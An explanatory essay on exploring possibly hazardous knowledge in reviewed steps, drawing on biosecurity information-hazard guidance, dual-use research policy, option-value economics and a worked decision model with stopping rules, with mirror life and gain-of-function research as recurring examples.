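# Exploring Hazardous Information in Steps, with a Safety Review after Each

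## What it means to explore hazardous information in steps

Stepwise engagement is a way of investigating a subject that may contain dangerous knowledge. The investigator takes a small step, and someone assesses what it revealed before they decide whether to take another. The elements of the practice come from biosecurity (the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of pathogens), the oversight of scientific research, and the testing of AI systems. Each field has its own terms for it, and the practice has no single founding text.

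The problem this practice addresses can arise outside laboratories. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, a user called "more better" asked where a non-expert should take a question that might itself be hazardous. The user had ideas about possible threats in an unfamiliar field and could not tell whether they were absurd or useful to people working against such threats. Because even looking for an answer seemed risky, the user was reluctant to type the question into a search engine or chatbot or to post it in public, and so kept the ideas private.

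The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied by asking whether the user was worried about trouble with the authorities, drawing public attention to a dangerous idea, or making it more visible to search engines and language models. The user meant the last two. Miller had no suggestion about search engines and language models, but for public forums he proposed asking very vague questions at first and waiting to see whether anyone urged caution. If nobody with more expertise raised an alarm, the user could gradually make the questions more specific until they got a satisfactory answer or credible experts asked them to stop. He also wanted the community to agree on a "safeword" for warning people off, preferably more than one, since in his view people treat many merely controversial topics as dangerous.

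A member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, offered to talk privately instead. The user could make contact through a short form, anonymously if they preferred, but should leave out sensitive details. They could then move to a phone call or another secure channel. Another respondent agreed that talking to an experienced person who is careful about such hazards is much better than writing up the concern, especially in public, but conceded that this approach does not scale very well.

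### Why a vague public question is a poor first step

Both pieces of advice proceed in steps. Miller's has the advantage that its early questions reveal little and experts get several chances to intervene. But each public question discloses information to everyone who reads the forum, including the people the user would least like to inform, and a series of ever narrower questions shows them where a worried person thinks the danger lies. If an expert objects at the fifth question, all five are already public, and the objection confirms that they were leading toward something hazardous. A safeword would have the same defect, because it would mark the threads most worth reading for anyone seeking hazardous information.

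Silence on an open forum also doesn't mean that experts consider the question safe. The right expert may never have opened the thread, or may have read the question without seeing what it could lead to. An expert who did see the danger has a good reason to say nothing, since a public warning would draw attention to it. As a hypothetical example, if one in twenty such questions is dangerous, and experts publicly warn about one in ten of the dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones, silence lowers the chance that a question is dangerous only from 5% to about 4.5%. If experts flagged nine in ten dangerous questions, silence would lower it to about 0.5%, but an open forum gives the user no reason to expect that.

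A private talk deals with both defects, because only one person hears the question and that person can say no. But the user must find someone suitable and trust their judgement, and specialists differ in how cautious they are. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps launch new charitable projects, compiled summaries of writing on the subject. These included a survey of effective altruists in which a few respondents thought certain groups were far more risk-averse than experts in the field find necessary. An over-cautious adviser may talk someone out of a harmless and useful line of thought.

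### Information hazards and dual-use research

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This standard definition excludes falsehoods, however damaging, but covers information that nobody has released yet and risks that never lead to harm. People often leave the term undefined or misapply it, which is largely why the forum post *What are information hazards?* exists. Nonlinear's summaries recommend saying "potential information hazard" when someone has only a general suspicion and no specific reason to expect harm.

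Bostrom's typology is long, running from spoilers for films to the collapse of insurance markets. Three of his types matter most for exploring a dangerous subject:

- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance that a capable developer needs, and the bare demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
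- An attention hazard lies in pointing. Someone who wants to do harm faces a vast search among possible methods, and anyone who shows concern about one of them shortens that search, even if every relevant fact is already in print.

Miller's advice is subject to the attention hazard, which has historical precedents. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount that when Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, then developed and used its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioweapons programme. In both cases, the people raising the alarm wanted to reduce the threat. Bostrom notes that concealment can backfire similarly, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

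How hazardous information is also depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues contrast nuclear weapons, which only an actor like a large state could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. They add that many harms require several pieces of knowledge together, so the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous. A newcomer to a field is badly placed to judge these hazards because they cannot tell which pieces are missing or who is looking for them.

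Much hazardous information is also useful. Research with legitimate aims is usually called dual-use if its results could also be used to do harm. This concern took hold in the life sciences after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. As *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes, governments led by the United States then began to ask whether information from beneficial research could be used destructively. Officials later defined a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", which covers life sciences work when it is reasonable to expect that someone could directly misapply the results, with serious and broad consequences for public health and safety.

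That class has proved hard to define. The same facts about a dangerous pathogen help both people who design countermeasures and people who want a weapon. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear lines separate harmful biological information from the rest, and that research outside any official list can still produce a hazard. The rules also keep changing. In July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency of the US health department, lists as the replacement for the 2024 dual-use policy.

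### The acts that engagement covers

To "engage with" a hazardous subject can mean several different things, and they differ greatly in what a person can take back afterwards.

| Act | What it leaves behind | What the person can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | An idea in one head | Not the idea, though the person can stop there and keep quiet |
| Searching | An answer, and a record of the query with whoever runs the service | Their own search history, but perhaps not the operator's copy |
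| Computing | Files, and the knowledge that the approach works | The files, if nobody has copied them |
| Experimenting | A physical material or a working system, and a result | The material, if none of it has escaped or gone astray |
| Writing down | A text that others can copy or steal | The text, as long as it is the only copy |
| Telling others | The same knowledge in other heads | Almost nothing |

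Thinking is mostly harmless, but Bostrom cautions that a person who has a good idea will feel tempted to share it. People also cannot decide to unlearn something. Bostrom quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the American atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin, and that "this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". He was speaking of guilt, but the remark also holds for technical knowledge.

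Searching feels like thinking, but it leaves a record that somebody else holds. Bostrom imagines a future dictator whose security service combs through years of emails and search queries, including ones people wrote before the dictator came to power, when they had no reason to be guarded. The forum user's unease about search engines and chatbots was therefore reasonable, although a single vague query among billions reveals far less than a public post.

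US funding policy treats computational work differently from experiments. The US Government bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. It exempts purely computational work unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to create an agent designed on a computer. This distinction is a sensible guard against accidents, since a file cannot infect anyone, but it does less to guard against information hazards. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a demonstration in which researchers redirected drug-design software so that within hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic. The researchers synthesised none of them, withheld the operational detail and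 published the result as a warning. Nobody knows how toxic the molecules would be, but the researchers showed, without entering a laboratory, how easily someone could redirect such software.

Experimenting adds a danger that researchers can partly remove. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result. This disposes of the material, but the researchers still know what they found. Whether the finding spreads then depends on what they write down and whom they tell.

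Researchers should be slowest to tell others what they have found. One commenter quoted by Nonlinear notes that disclosing a secret is much easier than making disclosed information secret again, so uncertainty is a reason to wait. Telling one discreet colleague is as irreversible as posting the information online, but it can do only limited damage. But scientists are under strong pressure to share their findings. Lewis and colleagues observe that funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public and that universities seldom grant tenure for papers their authors chose not to publish. A scientist who agrees only to run an experiment has often, in practice, also agreed to write it up and announce it.

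### Not starting, going all the way, or going in steps

Anyone who faces a possibly hazardous subject has three broad options. They can leave it alone, explore all of it before anyone assesses the danger of the findings (wholesale engagement), or engage stepwise, with a decision after each step on whether and how to continue.

Bostrom points out that one can respond to an information hazard simply by investing less in discovering certain things, which requires no censorship. In Nonlinear's summaries, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity, similarly asks people not to try to come up with new catastrophic biological threats or think about how someone might bring one about. Florian Dorner, who annotated the summaries, thought this was a good rule for most people but saw a problem with applying it to everyone. If the only people thinking about such threats were those hoping to cause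 them, the defenders could have massive blind spots. Those blind spots would endanger people who had no part in choosing to avoid the subject.

Most research proceeds by wholesale engagement, and for most research this is right. Bostrom allows that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowing are so much larger. Wholesale engagement goes wrong when the danger is real and the assessment comes last. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended against publishing experiments on whether a bird influenza virus could become transmissible between mammals. Two groups of virologists had already completed the experiments and submitted their papers, and one of the scientists had described the work at a conference. A moratorium on such research and a long series of international meetings followed, and Lewis and colleagues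 judge that the arguments for and against publishing were never really settled. They conclude from cases like this one that a public quarrel over whether to suppress a finding also publicises it, and that malicious readers can learn from the quarrel which approaches experts fear.

Their remedy is to decide before the work begins. They also concede that in many instances nobody could have predicted the hazard, and this is the best argument for going in steps. Investigators may lack the foresight to decide well at the outset, and by the end the hazard already exists. Going in steps adds decisions in between, when people know more than they did at the start but have not yet learned, built or told everything. At each step they can choose again among the responses Nonlinear lists, such as continuing without sharing, pausing to think about the risks, showing part of the findings to a few people,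 or dropping the subject.

Exploring in steps requires a review and a stopping rule as well as a division into stages. The review is a safety assessment after one step and before the next, by someone with the power to end the work. The stopping rule is a condition, written down before the step, under which the team will pause or quit. A team that divides a project into ten stages but always proceeds to the next has still engaged wholesale, however slowly it works. Miller's procedure has a stopping rule of sorts, since the user would stop if credible experts objected, but it has no review because nobody has agreed to do one, and every step involves telling others. The Open Philanthropy offer takes a better first step, a message that contains no sensitive detail and goes to people whose work includes judging such questions. Deciding whether steps of this better kind are worthwhile in a given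 case requires comparing probabilities and harms.

Real rules tend to combine the options. The US Government's new policy bans some research. It requires investigators doing other federally funded life sciences research to keep evaluating the work as it proceeds, and to stop immediately if it may have crossed into the banned category. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make such research safe, and that prohibiting work to detect, prevent and treat illness is itself a risk.

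## Deciding whether to begin, and whether steps help

The American ban and the microbiologists' objection to it both concern losses that may be irreversible. Economists worked out how to count such losses in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. It knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. It can still clear the forest next year if it waits, but it can't undo the clearing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting in such a situation. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open "quasi-option value",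 or often just "option value".

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which a government can clear a forest now or wait until it learns how valuable the forest is. After waiting, preserving the forest yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it yields 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to preserve the forest for ever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the government will preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. A planner who overlooked the chance to learn would therefore clear the forest today for anything above 190, even though clearing it today is only better than waiting if it yields more than 230.

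*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) proves that this value is never negative. It gives the example, using partly hypothetical figures, of a tract in Mexico that contains a wild relative of corn. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion for developing the tract and $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option was still worth $328 million, so immediate development made sense only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

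Irreversible actions can still be worth taking. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail, for example when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Option value can also matter less than errors in other estimates. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered more. Someone weighing a hazardous line of research should likewise worry first about misjudging the danger itself.

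Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is something to learn in the meantime. The last condition is easy to neglect. If a team shelves a worrying question for five years and nobody learns anything about the danger, the team will face the same decision with the same information.

### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

In the forest example, information about the forest arrives whether or not anyone cuts it down. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. A botanist, for example, can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the land. They contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the irreversible act produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. When learning is dependent,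 the case for some action is stronger, because we learn nothing by waiting. How much action makes sense depends on how quickly the information comes.

A team doing hazardous research can often learn a good deal without running the experiment, by reading published work, asking a specialist in private, or studying a proxy (a safer substitute for the hazardous thing). It makes sense to try these first, since they usually leave less to undo. Some questions can be answered only by the experiment itself, and then the natural first step is the smallest experiment from which the team would learn something.

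Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, put a value on such a partial step. In their model, developing more land raises the chance of learning something, much as drilling deeper makes a driller more likely to find out whether there is oil. "Testing value" is what the decision-maker gains from being able to learn this way, beyond any gain from learning by waiting. When waiting is the only way to learn, the best choice in the model is to develop all of the land or none of it. Testing value often makes it best to develop part of the land and then look at the results.

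Economists who apply these ideas to AI disagree about how far caution should go. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks of misuse over time. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better, because the harms come to light sooner and people can react. Gans's argument is weaker for hazardous information, since it may be too late to correct the harm by the time people notice it.

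The timing of a pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares AI developers who stop early to do safety research with developers who stop later. Stopping early is best if the research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons never go out of date. A later pause can be better if more capable models make the research more productive and early lessons would have gone out of date. But the developer must account for the protection it lacked in the meantime and any extra hazard during the later pause.

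### A model with one review

A short calculation can bring these considerations together for a team deciding whether to begin. The team thinks the subject is dangerous with probability p. If the subject is safe, finishing the work brings a benefit B, and if it is dangerous, finishing does net harm H. There is one review midway, by which time a dangerous subject has already done harm h. The review stops dangerous work with probability s (its sensitivity), wrongly stops safe work with probability f (its false-alarm rate), and costs c. All amounts are relative to not starting, which is therefore worth 0. The other two options are worth, on average:

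- Wholesale engagement: (1 − p)B − pH
- Stepwise engagement: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p[(1 − s)H + sh] − c

In the second formula, the first term is the benefit of safe work that passes the review. The expression in square brackets is the average harm from a dangerous subject. The harm is the full H if the review misses the danger and only h if the review catches it.

With the invented values p = 0.1, B = 10, H = 200, h = 10, s = 0.8, f = 0.1 and c = 0.5, wholesale engagement is worth 9 − 20 = −11, and stepwise engagement is worth 8.1 − 4.8 − 0.5 = +2.8. So a project that isn't worth taking on in one go can be worth starting if there is a decent review in the middle.

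With these numbers, working in steps is better than not starting only if the review's sensitivity, the share of dangerous projects it catches, is above about 65%. A review that catches 60% is far better than no review, but the project is still worth −1.0, so the team should leave the subject alone.

The answer also depends on how likely the danger seemed at first. With the other numbers unchanged, wholesale engagement is best if p is below about 1%, stepwise engagement is best between 1% and 15%, and above 15% the team shouldn't start. Doctors face the same kind of choice when they can withhold a treatment, give it at once, or first order a test that carries its own risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment to calculate two probabilities of disease between which the test is worthwhile.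 Reviewers can usually judge likelihood and harm only roughly, but a rough estimate of p may be enough in the invented example because the range for stepwise engagement is wide.

If h = 200, the first step already does all the harm, and stepwise engagement falls to −12.4, below the −11 for wholesale engagement. The review can no longer prevent any harm, but carrying it out still lowers the value by 0.5, and stopping safe work lowers it by another 0.9 on average. This is realistic, since in some past cases the danger came in one jump. A smaller amount of early harm is tolerable, since with the original numbers stepwise engagement stays better than not starting until h reaches 45, a little under a quarter of the full harm.

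The size of the first step usually affects both h and s, because a larger step does more harm and the reviewers learn more from it. The values of h and s in the next table are again invented, and everything else is unchanged.

| First step | Harm done by the review (h) | Sensitivity (s) | Value of stepwise engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 1 | 0.30 | −6.4 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0.80 | +2.8 |
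| Large | 60 | 0.95 | +0.9 |

The smallest step does the least harm by itself but gives the worst result here, because the reviewers see too little to recognise the danger and the team then finishes the work. A very small first step makes sense only if more reviews follow it.

### What more reviews add

Suppose each review catches a danger half the time, and any review can stop the work. If three reviews miss dangers independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5% of dangerous projects. If all three miss the same dangers, they catch 50%, the same as one review.

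More reviews also mean more false alarms. If each review has a 10% false-alarm rate, three independent reviews wrongly stop 27% of safe work (1 − 0.9³). Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the model above, replacing one early review with three independent ones at the same point raises the project's value from −2.9 to +1.7. If the three reviews always reach the same verdict, the value instead falls to −3.9, because the two extra reviews take resources but add no information.

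Three reviews after successive steps are worth less than three opinions after the first step, because later reviews catch the danger after more harm has been done. If the harm has reached 10, 50 and 100 by the time of the three reviews, the value is about −0.2, even if the team pays only for the reviews it reaches. Getting independent opinions early is therefore better than relying on a later review to catch what an earlier one missed. Independent opinions are hard to arrange, though, because three specialists who trained in the same field and read the same summary by the lead investigator will tend to miss the same things.

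When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the chance that someone will wrongly do so rises with the number of people. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for people on an introductory course, point out that twenty-four people may each think of a hazard and keep quiet, and the twenty-fifth can still spread it. If each of the twenty-five had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the hazard was safe to release, the chance that at least one would do so would be 72%.

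### What it costs to make a hazard known early

H is the largest number in the model and probably the hardest to estimate. It is a net figure, so if somebody else would have found the same thing later, H includes only the harm from its being known sooner.

Bakerlee and Alexanian offer an estimate of this kind, which they call contrived but illustrative. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses it now, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years, leaving the world exposed for the remaining 20. Disclosing it today would leave the world exposed for all 30 years, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to the time exposed, they conclude that disclosure could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total 30-year risk.

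The last step is mistaken. Half of 5% is 2.5% of the total risk, which would equal 2.5 percentage points of probability only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. If the total risk over 30 years were 10%, for example, early disclosure would raise it to 10.25%. That increase of 0.25 percentage points is a tenth of the stated figure, but it is still a serious increase in risk from a single disclosure, considering how many people such a catastrophe could kill.

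The result is also sensitive to the premises. If others would have found the design in one year instead of ten, disclosure would lengthen the exposure from 29 years to 30 and add only about 0.17% of the total risk. The estimate also assumes that every year of exposure is equally dangerous. Disclosure adds the first ten years, so if fewer people can use the design in those years than later, the estimate is too high.

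Bakerlee and Alexanian also think that people overestimate B. A software company can usually patch a flaw once it knows about it, but a specific biological weakness is often vastly harder to fix. Knowing about a particular threat may not change anyone's plans, because better indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines would be worth pursuing anyway. They accept that it is sometimes right to disclose a hazard very carefully, for instance to a few people who could develop countermeasures. But for most newcomers to the field, their argument suggests a low B and a high H, which in the model weighs against starting.

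### How tight a limit to set

A team that proceeds in steps must decide how far each step may go. Leaving this to the investigators is a problem because they get the credit for a discovery while other people bear much of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a similar conflict between a regulator and a firm that is irreversibly scaling up a technology. The firm gains more than its share if the technology turns out well, or suffers less than society if it turns out badly. They prove that, whatever the firm privately learns, the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. The intuition is that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so if even the firm wants to stay below the cap, society has no reason to object to the slower pace.

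Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be. In *When Information is Worth the Risk*, Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found with simulated robots that there is little point in exploring if the cap is too tight. Each robot had to map hidden hazards on a 15-by-15 grid. It learned about a square only by entering it, and if it failed on the way, it learned nothing from the rest of its path. The researchers sent out robots 40 times in each run and changed only the rule for choosing a path. The table gives averages for three of the rules, with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

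| Rule for choosing a path | Information gained | Robots lost to hazards | Robots lost for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the most information and ignore risk | 41.72 | 14.62 | 21.21 |
| Seek information, with a penalty in proportion to risk | 38.90 | 8.00 | 16.22 |
| Seek information, but never take a path with more than a 35% risk of failure from hazards | 8.18 | 1.27 | 9.96 |

The penalty cut losses to hazards by 45% and the information gathered by about 7%. The hard limit cut those losses by 91%, but it also cut the information by 80%. Robots under the hard limit still broke down for ordinary mechanical reasons, so they gathered less than half as much information per robot lost as robots that ignored risk. The researchers labeled some policies "degenerate" because they kept the robots so close to base, and left those policies out of the main analysis.

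A 35% limit on the risk of destruction is tight when the robot has explored little. If it expects a hazard in one square out of ten, and a hazard destroys it 70% of the time, a path through six unexplored squares already exceeds the limit. The robot can't find out that those squares are safe without entering them, so it keeps avoiding them.

This was only a simulation, and a lost robot can be replaced. When a mistake could kill people who had no say in the research, giving up 80% of the information may well be justified. But a team should notice when its limit rules out every step that could teach it anything, because it has then in effect chosen not to start and may as well skip the reviews.

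### When steps help

In the one-review model, stepwise engagement beats wholesale engagement when p × s × (H − h) is greater than (1 − p) × f × B + c. The left side is the harm the team can expect the review to prevent. The right side is the expected benefit lost to false alarms plus the cost of the review. With the original numbers it is 15.2 against 1.4. If any factor on the left is close to zero, the steps achieve almost nothing, which gives the first three of these conditions:

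- The danger is a real possibility. If it is negligible, the team can simply do the work.
- The first step tells the reviewers something about the danger that they could not have learned more safely, and they are able to recognise what they see.
- Most of the possible harm still lies ahead at the time of the review.
- Someone can stop the work and would really do so. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, notes that a series of decisions counts as an option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the losses, and a later decision that matters. Sensitivity in the model is the chance that dangerous work stops, so if a team's funding depends on finishing, its sensitivity may be close to zero however perceptive its reviewers are.
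- The benefit is large enough for stepwise engagement to beat not starting as well. A poor review can improve greatly on wholesale engagement and still leave a project that nobody should begin.

If no first step meets these conditions, the team has to choose between carrying out the whole project and not starting it. In the example, where there is a one-in-ten chance of a harm twenty times the benefit, the team should not start.

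## Dividing the work into steps

A team can meet all of these conditions and still divide the work badly. It might take ten careful steps towards an answer nobody needs, or put almost all of the danger into the second one. Four rules prevent most such mistakes:

1. Say first which decision the inquiry serves and what finding would change it.
2. Take the least hazardous informative step first.
3. Make no step large enough to complete the hazard by itself.
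4. Write the stopping rule before the step.

### Starting from a decision

Suppose a foundation is choosing between better ventilation for public buildings and a new vaccine programme, and someone proposes a workshop on which new pathogens would be most dangerous. The workshop could produce hazardous ideas, and it probably wouldn't affect the choice, since ventilation helps against airborne diseases in general. The choice depends more on how much ventilation costs and how far it reduces infection, and anyone can study both safely.

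Bakerlee and Alexanian advise discussion groups to focus on "decision-relevant cruxes", the questions whose answers would change what someone does. They worked out their own priorities mostly from historical weapons programmes and published experiments, with little brainstorming of new hazards. This is only the experience of two people, and they can't know whether the details they avoided would have changed their conclusions. They accept that people further into a biosecurity career occasionally need to talk through a specific threat before deciding what to work on. Even then, anyone who wants the details should be able to name the decision that depends on them.

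*ResearchLoop* (2026) describes similar discipline for AI agents that do research. The software rejects any task that isn't tied to a research question, a standard of evidence and a permitted scope. It keeps the overall direction in a file that the agents can read but not change. A human team can do much the same by writing a page that lists the decision, the options, and the findings that would favour each option. If no finding would change the decision, the team doesn't need the inquiry.

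### The order and size of steps

To pick a first step, a team can list the steps it might take, cross out any that couldn't affect the decision or that the reviewers would learn nothing from, and choose the safest one left.

General facts usually come before specific ones. Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable with people mentioning that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen their orders properly, but they consider a list of those companies an information hazard. A legislator deciding whether to make screening compulsory needs only the general fact, while an inspector enforcing the law needs the list and can get it privately.

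The third rule matters most when a completed hazard can't be contained. Mirror bacteria are an extreme case. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and many scientists think nobody should ever make one. According to *Mirror Life*, an overview by the American research organisation RAND, once a viable mirror organism exists, knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly and make containment impossible. A review after that step would come too late. The UK Government has suggested that regulators could limit the size of mirror DNA, so that researchers can still make useful small molecules but not a complete genome that could copy itself.

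The size of a step depends far more on what people already know than on how much work the step takes. An afternoon's calculation is a very large step if it supplies the last missing piece of a harmful method. The same calculation might have been harmless ten years earlier, when other pieces were still missing.

Teams sometimes divide hazardous work among several people so that nobody learns all of it. This limits what any one person could leak, but also what they can notice. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a researcher recalls working on one part of the subject without being equipped to consider what it might mean for ecology or human health. The researcher joined the early discussions of the danger only because of separate work on biosafety. A team that divides its work this way should have at least one reviewer who knows enough about all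 the parts to see what they imply together.

### Where to put the boundaries

Some points in a research project are better than others for pausing to review the risks. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes research as a slope with acceptable work at the top and disaster at the bottom. It calls the slope slippery when reaching one point practically guarantees reaching the next. The paper calls for barriers along the way, where scientists and the public reassess the benefits and risks before anyone continues.

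A good barrier, in their account, makes it clear to everybody when someone has crossed it. Their example is human gene editing, where the line between changes that affect only an existing person and changes that descendants inherit has held for about 50 years. A line between serious and non-serious diseases would be much weaker, because people can't agree on what counts as serious, and research could slide from one ambiguous case to the next. A barrier also needs some moral significance. A limit on how intelligent the animals in an experiment can be would lack this, because researchers would have no good reason to stop at one point on the scale instead of another.

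The barrier should also be well short of the danger. If it were close, a careless person could easily cross it, and scientists and companies that had invested in getting that far would press to continue. Devaraj and colleagues doubt that anyone would do the work leading up to some of the later barriers if crossing them were forbidden. This suggests asking whether each proposed step would be worth taking if the team never took the next one. If not, the team will find it hard to stop there, whatever the reviewers say.

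The approach has a precedent in research on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies proposed contained trials, then field trials, then monitoring after release, with a reassessment and a possible stopping point at each phase. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance that trigger a reassessment. They would let low-risk work proceed and restrict work on anything that replicates itself.

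The stopping rule should be specific enough for anyone to check, such as "We will stop if the test succeeds more than twice in ten attempts, or if the reviewer hasn't replied by Friday." A rule like "We will stop if the results are worrying" leaves the decision to people who have just made an exciting discovery and may not be worried enough. The team has to write the rule down before the step, because afterwards it will know which wording lets it carry on.

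### Learning without the specifics

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest several ways to think about threats without inventing new ones. The first is to use well-known historical cases, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet biological weapons programme. These cases show how governments, scientists and terrorists behave, and discussing them adds little to what a malicious person could already find. But they are little help in understanding a danger that has no precedent.

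A group can use a "black box" threat, described only by its effects. Bakerlee and Alexanian offer an imaginary respiratory virus that is as contagious as measles and has a 99% fatality rate, and they rule out any speculation about the biology behind it. A city could use this virus to plan how many masks to store or how to keep its water supply running when workers fall ill. The city couldn't use it to estimate how likely such a virus is, because the description leaves out everything that would make the virus possible or impossible.

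The group can also study broad defences, which require few details about any particular threat. Besides better indoor air and protective equipment, Bakerlee and Alexanian mention systems that look for unfamiliar genetic material in samples and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. Some broad defences, such as certain vaccine technologies, raise dual-use concerns of their own.

These methods are harder to keep to in conversation, where people can take five small steps in a minute with no review between them. When a discussion drifts towards hazardous detail, the guidance offers four responses:

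- **Interrupt.** Say that you're uncomfortable with where the discussion is going. This is easier if the group has agreed beforehand that anyone may do so.
- **Reframe.** Return to a historical example, a black box or the decision the group is trying to make.
- **Redirect.** Change the subject without explaining why, if an explanation would draw attention to the hazard.
- **Act later.** Talk to the speaker, the facilitator or someone more experienced afterwards, or let it go.

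Interrupting is clearer and helps the group learn where to stop. Redirecting reveals less, but the speaker may return to the idea later, so it often makes sense to follow up in private. If the same group keeps drifting into dangerous topics, Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend speaking up about the pattern or asking for help.

They admit that such norms are "awful" for a field's ability to think, since caution limits new ideas and makes the field harder for newcomers to understand. They also advise against small groups of trusted people brainstorming threats in private, partly because it is hard to tell who is trustworthy. Their default may be too restrictive for a specialist who can act on what they learn, and they acknowledge that the case for engaging is different for such a person.

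### Research that prepares and research that enables

A government considering a ban often wants more evidence first. Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The research that would inform a policy on mirror life might also make mirror life easier to create, or give policymakers a false sense of security. Many apparent gaps in knowledge are technical barriers, and the world is protected partly because nobody knows how to overcome them.

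Their framework separates gaps that researchers can safely fill to improve preparedness from those where the work would be dual-use research of concern. A spreadsheet accompanying the post lists specific gaps of the first kind. The distinction depends on what an answer would let people do. For example, studying how quickly hospitals notice unfamiliar infections helps with preparedness and doesn't bring anyone closer to making an organism. Getting a missing component to work removes a barrier, even if the researchers call the study a risk assessment.

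Some studies do both, and these are the hard cases. For instance, researchers might have to make part of a hazardous organism before they can test a treatment against it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies", so even defensive work would have limits. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. Until one does, someone outside the team should check its judgement that its work is defensive, because that judgement alone is weak evidence.

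### What proxies can and cannot show

One way around the evidence dilemma is to study a proxy, such as a harmless relative of a pathogen, a single component of a system, or a simulation. Much less harm follows if the proxy escapes or the results leak, and the researcher can often repeat the work and show it to more people. Fady and colleagues discuss proxies in a separate note.

Indirect evidence was enough for scientists to conclude that nobody should make mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they built their case largely on existing experiments and established principles of biology. Several had once regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds without having made one.

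But results from a proxy may not carry over to a whole mirror bacterium. Nobody has observed one, so the danger could be smaller or larger than the evidence suggests. Overestimating the danger may mean losing some useful research, but underestimating it may lead a team to do something irreversible.

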